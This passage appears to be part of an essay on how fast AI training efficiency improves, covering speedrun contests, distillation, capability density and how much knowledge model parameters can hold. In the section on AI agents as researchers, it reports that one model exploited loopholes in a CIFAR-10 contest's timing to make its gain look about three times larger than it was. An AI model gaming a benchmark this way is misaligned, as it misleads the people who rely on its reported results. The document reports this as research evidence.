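Two speed contests show what happens when many people work on one problem for years. In the nanoGPT contest, entrants race to train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its prediction error on a fixed body of text falls to 3.28, the level reached by a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model. The data and the approximate size of the model stay the same. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026.

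The older CIFAR-10 contest measures how quickly a model can be trained to sort small photographs into ten categories with 94 percent accuracy. Cambridge Network reports an early record of 341 seconds on a single chip, and Lambda's *ResNet9* describes the drop to 79 seconds. By 2024, Jordan had cut the time to 3.29 seconds, as reported in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*.

| Contest | Date | Record | Hardware |
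|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | May 2024 | 45 minutes | 8 H100s |
| nanoGPT | January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 8 H100s |
| nanoGPT | about October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 8 H100s |
| nanoGPT | March 2026 | 86 seconds | 8 H100s |
| nanoGPT | June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | 8 H100s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 341 seconds | 1 chip |
| CIFAR-10 | by 2019 | 79 seconds | 1 V100 |
| CIFAR-10 | April 2024 | 3.29 seconds | 1 A100 |
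| CIFAR-10 | later | 2.59, then 1.98 seconds | 1 A100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | 1.83 seconds | 1 A100 |

Progress slowed in both contests but didn't stop. The nanoGPT record time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and 2.3-fold in the next seventeen. One RTX 4090 would need roughly an hour to complete the June 2026 record run. The CIFAR-10 record time fell 43-fold from 79 seconds, or about 17-fold after adjusting for the faster chip, but less than twofold of that came after April 2024.

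Much of the early speedup in the nanoGPT contest came from catching up with published research. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3 times, and ones invented in the contest 1.6 times. This fits the view that a field quickly uses up the savings already available and then has to work hard for more. However, a third of the later records came from new ideas, compared with one of the first twenty. That one idea, an optimizer called Muon, has since been used to train very large models such as Kimi K2.

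The contests also show how easily people mistake a pause in progress for a limit. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the nanoGPT record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by 20 percent in three months. One reader commented on the post that they had thought the contest was saturated. Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks training efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude, especially if the rules allowed larger design changes.

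Neither target is close to a dangerous ability, and the savings may be smaller for harder targets. Jordan's methods took 3.29 seconds to reach 94 percent on CIFAR-10, 10.4 seconds to reach 95 percent and 46.3 seconds to reach 96 percent. A trick that saves a second in reaching 94 percent may not save any time in reaching 96 percent.

### Longer records from chess and computer science

Chess programs have a much longer history. The comparisons with Deep Blue showed that better software kept bringing gains for decades, and those gains also seem to depend on scale.

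The broadest survey of algorithms is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, one of Gundlach's co-authors. They traced 113 families of algorithms, each for one standard problem such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14 percent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 percent of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

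The gain from a better algorithm can grow with the size of the problem. An algorithm that takes n log n steps instead of n² needs about 100 times fewer steps on a list of 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer on a list of a million.

The survey supports neither hypothesis for all problems. Some problems yield a huge saving but many never do, and nobody knows which group learning to think belongs to. The fast Fourier transform showed that a lack of progress doesn't prove an algorithm already uses the least computation possible. Intelligence also lacks the exact definition that textbook problems have, so there are many more ways to approach it. I therefore expect more room for savings than the typical algorithm family had.

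### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now enter these contests. As recently as 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested only whether they could reproduce 19 of the nanoGPT records that people had already set. If they can set new records, they might find savings that people would never have found, or they might just use up the remaining savings faster.

Most results from the first half of 2026 seem to come from applying known ideas faster. METR counts four nanoGPT records up to March that are credited to an AI agent along with a person, and all four import or adapt existing methods. It adds that four is too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One of the agents noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human entrant had missed.

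A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents built on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 percent, by combining and tuning published methods. In one phase, the agents had to propose original ideas, and none beat the baseline. The search took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, equal to almost ten years on an RTX 4090, though anyone can now copy the result for free.

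In June, the company Recursive announced in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) that its automated system had set new records in three tests. In the nanoGPT test, BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports a time of 77.5 seconds, against 79.7 for the best human entry. In another test, the system started from a plain Transformer and slightly beat the best community result. It was strikingly quick to repeat progress that people had already made, but it may have remembered some of their improvements rather than finding them itself.

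Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* found that current models had memorized earlier record programs for CIFAR-10. Fulcrum asked three models to beat the 1.98-second record. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed. Claude Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds by training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. It also exploited loopholes in the timing, which made its gain look like 22 percent. After Fulcrum removed them, the gain was 7.6 percent.

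Shrinking the pictures was a familiar trick in contests with larger photographs, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. People had left a known saving unused for years, even in a contest this small and popular. AI systems can probably find many more such savings. The agents of spring 2026 showed no sign that they could also find an advance as important as the Transformer. But stronger models have since produced new mathematics, so I think that failure is weak evidence of what AI systems can't do.

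Limited compute could hold back automated research. If most savings come from scale-dependent improvements, researchers need large training runs both to find them and to benefit from them. Ho thinks this makes runaway progress through software alone less likely, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would bring efficiency gains of five orders of magnitude in a year. Whitfill and colleagues use a forecasting model that rules out runaway progress by assumption, because it ties progress in methods to spending on compute. Data might also be a constraint, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would slow runaway progress but not stop it.

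Forethought's notes on scale-dependence add that larger clusters may let researchers find improvements that nobody could have noticed before. By the same logic, many of those improvements would be useless in a small training run.

Compute is much less of a constraint on the search for ways to train on a gaming card. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could complete about 130 training runs a day, each using as much compute as an RTX 4090 can supply in a year. A large AI company could therefore try tens of thousands of such methods a year at full size, without extrapolating from smaller tests.

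## Distillation and the rising capability of small models

A company that wants a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can use distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). This doesn't require a more efficient way to learn from raw text. Small models have improved very quickly, and distillation probably accounts for much of that improvement.

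### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Take the unfinished sentence "The nurse listened to the patient's". A good teacher might give 60 percent to "heart", 25 percent to "chest", 10 percent to "lungs" and 5 percent to everything else. A web page that contains the sentence has only one ending, say "heart". Training on that page adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss:

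loss = −ln q("heart")

Here q is the probability the student gives to a token. This raises q for "heart" and lowers it for all other tokens, including the perfectly good "lungs". A student with a teacher can match the whole list instead:

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w), added up over every token w

where p is the teacher's probability. This loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

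Each sentence now gives the student far more information. To learn from raw text that "lungs" comes next 10 percent of the time, give or take one percentage point, a model would have to see the sentence about 900 times with its various endings. Most sentences appear only once, so a model trained the ordinary way has to estimate such probabilities from similar sentences, which the teacher has already done.

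Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the usual version of the method in 2015:

loss = (1 − α) × (−ln q(correct token)) + α × T² × Σ p_T(w) × ln(p_T(w) ÷ q_T(w))

The first part is ordinary training on real text. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The temperature, T, flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. If the teacher gives three tokens 90, 9 and 1 percent, a temperature of 2 turns these into about 70, 22 and 7 percent. Flattening also weakens the training signal, and the factor T² corrects for this.

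DistilBERT was an early success. The company Hugging Face made it in 2019 from BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. Hugging Face also gave it a head start by copying every second layer of BERT. A developer without BERT would have had to train both models, which would have taken 103 percent of BERT's training compute.

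### Learning from written reasoning

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's full output, and it is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. Someone who can only chat with a closed model gets text. They can still collect its answers, along with any reasoning it shows, and train the student to predict them token by token:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(token i, given the tokens before it)

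This method trains the student with the ordinary loss, but on unusually good text. A reasoning model writes out nearly all of its steps, including its checks and abandoned attempts, whereas a textbook often skips many of the steps to an answer. The student therefore has only small steps to learn.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. Epoch AI lists the one with 32 billion parameters at 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size and generation scored 47 percent. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, and that model reached only 55 percent.

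Researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained the same Qwen model on only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 60. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and used at most 2.5e19 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 gaming card could do in under two days if it had enough memory. A thousand solutions can't have taught the model much science. It must have already known most of what it needed and learned to use that knowledge by reasoning at length, which takes more computation for every answer.

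A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared this method with reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. Distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and produced a higher-scoring model than reinforcement learning, which took 17,920. This is probably because reinforcement learning provides only one success-or-failure signal per attempt, while a teacher provides feedback on each of thousands of tokens.

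### Capability density

Capability density measures how much a model can do for its size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define it as

density = N̂(S) ÷ N

where N is the model's number of parameters, S is its test score and N̂(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

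Two models with the same score have the same N̂, so we can compare their densities from their sizes alone. MiniCPM-2.4B, from February 2024, roughly matched Mistral 7B, released four months earlier. MiniCPM's density was therefore about 7 ÷ 2.4 = 2.9 times Mistral's.

Finding N̂ takes a curve that links size to score, and Xiao and colleagues fitted it in two steps because very small models score no better than chance. They first trained six small networks, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured how badly each network predicted worked answers to the test questions and fitted

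error = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. They then took better-trained models, with half a billion parameters or more, and fitted an S-shaped curve from error to test score. Running both steps backward, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens, turns any score into a reference size.

They applied this to 29 open models released from early 2023 on, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024 the best models reached about 3. The highest density doubled every 3.3 months, according to a line fitted to the record holders, and the team named this trend the densing law. The 2025 journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that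 pace, the model size needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year.

A smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Llama 3 8B does about as well as Llama 1 65B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with an eighth of the parameters, so its density is about eight times higher. But Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, which took about 7.2e23 FLOP, a third more than the 5.5e23 for the older model. The densing law is therefore evidence about the memory and computation needed to run a model, and it can't be added to the estimates of how fast the compute needed for training has fallen.

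The rate itself is also open to doubt. The trend line depends only on the models that set density records, so a few models tuned to the tests could make it steeper. Xiao and colleagues left out chat versions of the models for this reason, but they concede that many developers now mix test-like material into pretraining. Their largest reference model has 0.83 billion parameters, so giving a 4-billion-parameter model a density of 3 means extrapolating the size curve to 12 billion parameters, about fifteen times further. The team also makes the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in its results.

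Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds an exception to the trend, in that newer models know no more obscure facts than older models of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and confirmed the result, but they don't think it refutes the densing law for reasoning and coding. They still call the densing law paper "very suspect", without giving their reasons.

Shrinking an existing model seems to be harder than the trend suggests. Xiao and colleagues looked at five small models that Meta, Google and Nvidia made by distilling larger ones or cutting parts out of them. Only one, Gemma 2 9B, had more capability per parameter than its original. The researchers suspect the other four got too little training. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's score, but keeping the last few percent can take many parameters.

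### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

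Later results suggest that the gap hasn't grown much. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on a combined index of many tests. The lag behind the best version of GPT-5 was longer. The small model also trailed far behind on factual knowledge.

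Its successor from August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on the index. That was one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, as Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The best closed models had scored 57 in April. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* puts Qwen3.8-27B and the slightly larger Nanbeige4.3-33B at the top of their size class.

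The scores below, in percent, come from Qwen's own tests of the model and from Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in the same family, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. A dash means the pages have no figure.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 | – | – |
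| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 83.9 | 90.3 | 88.8 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 13.3 | 42.2 | – | 56.6 | 70.0 |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 | – | – |
| Agents' Last Exam (difficult multi-step tasks) | 10.6 | 20.4 | – | – | – |

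The small model matches a large model from earlier in the year on science questions and contest problems. On the harder software tasks, it scores 42 to Fable 5's 70, and it fails four out of five tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Still, its DeepSWE score is more than three times that of the previous version, which is the same size. Two of the comparisons with Opus 4.6 are doubtful, because Qwen corrected some of the SWE-bench Pro tasks but used Anthropic's published figure for Opus, and because Qwen designed CoWorkBench itself. Frontier models have also improved since August, most recently with GPT-6.2 Astra.

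At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 4090 with room for working space. The compression may lower its test scores by a few points. The card can read the whole model from memory about 75 times a second, and it must do so once for each token, so it generates at most 75 tokens a second for one user. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens during the Artificial Analysis tests. One card, working on one answer at a time, would need at least 15 days to generate that many.

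Small models save much more memory than arithmetic. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B beats the company's earlier 397-billion-parameter model on every major coding test. But the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so the small one does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Qwen3.8-Max has 89 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but does only 3.5 times as much arithmetic. Small models therefore suit gaming cards, which are fast but have little memory.

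### Falling prices for running models

If models of a given ability need less memory and arithmetic, companies should be able to charge less for using them. Xiao and colleagues point out that a million tokens from a GPT-3.5-level model cost $20 in December 2022 and 7.5 cents in August 2024, about a 270th as much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

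Prices per token exaggerate the gain, since newer models write many more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running an entire test, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by an estimated 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

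Part of that comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can host, so nobody can charge much above cost. The price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves the 3.2-fold fall that Tadepalli relied on. On a test of competition mathematics, the fall is 3.3-fold. The intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. When they included all open models, rather than only the best value at each date, the hardware-adjusted price on GPQA Diamond showed no clear fall.

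The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. A capability's price seems to fall quickly just after the capability appears, then more slowly. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models got bigger and reasoned for longer.

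*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the threefold yearly gain to distillation. Small models learn from the largest ones, so as the largest improve, the small ones reach scores that once required a bigger model. If so, the price of running a model with a given score will keep falling only as long as someone keeps paying for better large models to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation together with better data and new network designs, so their figures can't be used to test this explanation.

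### Who pays for the teacher

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model shows how much computing power is left out when only a distilled model's last training step is counted. The table assumes that the 800,000 examples from R1, the teacher model, averaged 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain the teacher on 14.8 trillion tokens | 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 | 3.3e24 |
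| Pretrain the student's starting model on 18 trillion tokens | 6 × 3.25e10 × 1.8e13 | 3.5e24 |
| Write the examples | 2 × 3.7e10 × 4e9 | 3e20 |
| Train the student on them once | 6 × 3.25e10 × 4e9 | 8e20 |

The distillation, shown in the last two rows, takes about a six-thousandth of the total computation. An RTX 4090 could do that much arithmetic in about eleven weeks at its 16-bit speed. A hobbyist who did this at home would be starting from 6.8e24 FLOP of other people's computation, though a headline saying the hobbyist had "trained" the model might be accurate.

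A student therefore lowers the upper bound on running compute at once, but for training from nothing, the bound has to include the teacher.

It makes more sense to count the teacher's compute only if people could not have written the text themselves. The minimum covers every possible method, and a method may use any text, whoever wrote it, which is an argument for never counting the teacher. But a finished model's parameters are also a file. If the compute used to make existing files didn't count, the minimum training compute for every existing capability would be zero, because anyone could copy the model. A small team could write 1,000 worked solutions in a few months, so the last step of s1-32B didn't strictly need an AI teacher. Four billion tokens, or about 3 billion words, would take one person 12,000 years of work at 1,000 careful words a day.

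The developer of the first dangerous system can't distill it from a stronger one, because no stronger one exists. Weaker models can still help by writing practice problems or cleaning up data, but any ability they lack has to come from the new system's own training. If today's methods still apply, that means a large training run in a data center. The developer can then distill a small version fairly quickly, and has commercial reasons to do so.

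Outsiders can't start distilling the system's abilities into a small model until they can use the system or download one like it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. With an open teacher, outsiders can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities as well as its text. Adding the time it takes to make a good small student gives a lag similar to the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured for models that run on gaming cards. The lag could be longer for a dangerous ability that depends on long tasks, where small models are weakest. If the developer never gave anyone access, outsiders would have nothing to distill until somebody else built an equally capable system.

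### Whether a student can pass its teacher

If a student model is trained only to copy its teacher, there is no reason to expect it to become better than the teacher, because its loss is lowest when it gives exactly the same answers. To surpass the teacher, it needs another source of information about which answers are right.

Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming. Suppose a teacher model solves a certain kind of problem in 30 percent of its attempts. If it tries each problem 16 times and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once on 99.7 percent of them. A developer can train the student model only on the successful attempts, and the student may then solve far more than 30 percent of the problems on its first attempt. Developers can also train a student to immediately give the answers that its teacher reached after long reasoning.

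DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, took this furthest. A network suggested moves in the board game Go, and a search explored where they led, usually finding a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to suggest the moves the search had found, then repeated the cycle. Each version's teacher was the previous version combined with search, which played slightly better than the network alone. Starting from random play, the system took three days to overtake the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

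The evidence that a student model can surpass its teacher is weaker when there is no reliable way to check its answers. In a 2023 experiment, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did much better than its teacher on language tasks, though not as well as it is capable of doing. But it was far larger than its teacher and already had most of the ability, which isn't true of a small model trained by a large one. A small model might still surpass its teacher in a narrow field such as coding, where it can practice on problems with known answers, but that practice takes additional computation. The reinforcement learning that Qwen tried on its 8-billion-parameter model would have taken a single data-center chip two years.

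## Knowledge that cannot be compressed into fewer parameters

Practice can make a small model better at solving problems, but it can't teach the model what year an obscure university opened. The model has to store that year or look it up. Facts like this are the strongest evidence that a capable system can't be shrunk indefinitely, although they set a minimum for its memory, not for the number of operations it performs.

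### Why an arbitrary fact takes a fixed number of bits

Suppose a person is equally likely to have been born on any of 67,200 dates, the number of days in 200 years of twelve 28-day months. Identifying the date takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16, yes-or-no answers, so storing it takes about 16 bits. A better design cannot reduce that number, because nothing else the system has learned helps predict the date.

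The same reasoning applies to a whole model. A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(P × b) different states. If N unrelated facts can each take V equally likely values, there are V^N possible sets of facts, and a model that answers every question correctly needs a different state for each set. Therefore

P × b ≥ N × log₂ V.

Few real facts are completely arbitrary. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li gives the example of a founding year. Anyone can guess that it falls in the last 500 years or so, but specifying the exact year still takes about 9 bits.

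The formula would let a 16-bit parameter hold 16 bits of facts. Trained networks hold far less.

### How much trained networks hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge networks can store by training them on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. These facts and the person's gender contained 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The networks had 1 million to 500 million parameters and trained on up to 10 million people, seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how much each network had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. The best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter whatever their shape, and none stored more than 2.3. The networks could also use the facts to answer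 questions, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the amount a network stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

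Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from differences in what the tests measure, since reproducing a string is easier than answering a question in new words. The set-up also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a test on random labels, using very small networks, the smallest of which held about 4,900 bits. Morris and colleagues note that ordinary training may not find the best settings, so their figure is a lower bound on what a network could hold.

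Storing even 2 bits per parameter takes a lot of repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When seven-eighths of the training text was also junk, they stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, like the site name on a web page, raised that to half.

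### Newer models don't remember more for their size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests whether models have become better at storing facts. Its 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, from the capital of Portugal to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li set the tiers with six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs in the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model can answer it and the third can't. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

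In the revised version of the study, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number used for each token, which suggests that facts are spread across the whole network.

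Li then compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of a fixed size, scores on obscure facts rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent interval of −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement. If the densing law applied to such facts, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which require more reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

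Li also ran the calculation in reverse, to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two serious faults in the original version. The scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but the code then raised any negative tier score to zero, which the paper said it did not do. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more often. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, with "Greenland" as the correct answer, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons.

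Correcting both faults cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust the lower number either, and take the large drop as a sign that the method is unreliable. Li, who had produced the study with AI agents in about four days, agreed that the method can't yet estimate the size of closed models. The revised study no longer penalizes wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

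The finding of no time trend was much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, without the open reference models, and with and without the scoring fault. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero each time.

That is good evidence that developers haven't found a denser way to store obscure facts, but it doesn't show that none exists. They have little commercial reason to teach a model the opening dates of minor schools, so they may not have tried. Small models may also have unused capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each. If they are right, a 27-billion-parameter model that gets a textbook fact wrong probably has enough capacity to store it, but was trained on it too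 rarely or amid too much junk.

### How much memory a person's knowledge would take

The one-card estimate originally assumed that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or roughly 1e11 bits. This figure was based on GPT-3, which might compress to 100 gigabytes and contain 100 times as much knowledge of words, celebrities, insects and so on as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 8e10 bits.

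The factor of 100 is a guess, and one critic found it implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. The reply was that people are better mainly at working out what they don't know, which needn't require storing more facts. The starting figure may also be too high, because GPT-3 could hold only 44 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter. However, Kim Peek's memory suggests a higher estimate. He reportedly memorized about 9,000 books nearly word for word, which alone might take 3 gigabytes to store, even with efficient coding.

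Taking 1e11 bits as the amount to store, a network would need

1e11 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 28 billion parameters, or 1e11 ÷ 2 = 50 billion parameters.

The memory this takes depends on the precision of each parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter of a trained network in 8 bits instead of 16 lost almost no knowledge, but storing it in 4 bits cut the network's capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The table excludes working space.

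| Capacity assumed | Bits used per parameter | Parameters needed | Memory | RTX 4090 cards (24 gigabytes each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 16 | 28 billion | 56 GB | 3 |
| 3.6, if 8-bit storage keeps it | 8 | 28 billion | 28 GB | 2 |
| 2 (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 16 | 50 billion | 100 GB | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 billion | 50 GB | 3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 143 billion | 71 GB | 3 |
| Perfectly compressed file, no network | – | – | 12.5 GB | 1 |

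None of the networks fits on one RTX 4090, but most need only two or three times its memory. On these figures, a network takes more memory when its parameters are stored at 4 bits than at 8, because it needs nearly three times as many parameters to hold the same facts. But Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one compression method, and applied it after training. A 4-bit network that kept 2 bits of knowledge per parameter would need 25 gigabytes, slightly more than the card has.

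Only the last row is a true minimum, and it depends entirely on the estimate of 1e11 bits. With the later estimate of 100 gigabytes for a person's knowledge, a network storing 2 bits in each 8-bit parameter would need 400 gigabytes of memory, or 17 cards.

### Looking facts up instead

A machine doesn't have to keep all its facts in the network. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024. At six bytes a word, that is 27 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a cheap memory card. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which looking up facts worked for less popular subjects where the models' memory failed.

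Looking facts up also avoids a lot of training compute. About 2 billion invented biographies would hold 1e11 bits. If each is roughly 70 tokens long and has to be repeated 1,000 times, a 50-billion-parameter network would have to process 1.5e14 tokens to learn them, which takes about 4.4e25 FLOP. That is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and would take one RTX 4090 about 17,000 years. Copying the same facts onto a disk takes minutes. People often remember something after seeing it once or twice, so the need for this much repetition is probably a weakness of current training methods rather than a requirement of learning in general.

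IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, found its answers by searching about a billion documents on 90 servers. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, tested how much of that ability now fits in a small network that cannot look anything up. They gave Qwen2.5-14B, compressed to 9 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, all 529,939 clues in an open collection covering 41 seasons of the show.

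The model answered 67.0 percent correctly, compared with 75.4 percent for Watson on all the clues in its contest. The model took 4.6 hours on a single workstation-class graphics card. It did best on science (88 percent) and places (87 percent) and much worse on wordplay (58 percent), so some of its errors have little to do with missing facts. The grading also rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the official ones.

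Memorized clues can't explain much of the score, because the model still correctly answered 65 percent of the 8,950 clues broadcast after its training data ended. Most of those clues were presumably about old facts, so this result isn't evidence that the model had information about later events. Watson won its match on clues that were new to it, so Noever and McKee must be wrong to claim that it would have scored zero on clues written after it was built.

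If Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for 4-bit storage applies here, the 9-gigabyte file holds only about 1e10 bits of facts, a tenth of the estimate for a person. That is apparently enough to answer two-thirds of a very broad quiz. The rest seems harder to answer. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, answered 96 percent of a sample of 300 older clues and 95 percent of 300 newer ones.

Training matters as well as size at this scale. On a smaller set of clues with more lenient grading, Qwen2.5-14B scored 71.5 percent and Qwen2.5-32B only slightly more, at 73.9. Phi-3-14B, whose training favored reasoning and code over trivia, scored 58.2, well below the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 67.9. A developer who wants a small model to reason well can evidently give up some of its general knowledge, and much of what is missing could be stored on a disk for the model to look up.

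### Knowledge that has to be ready

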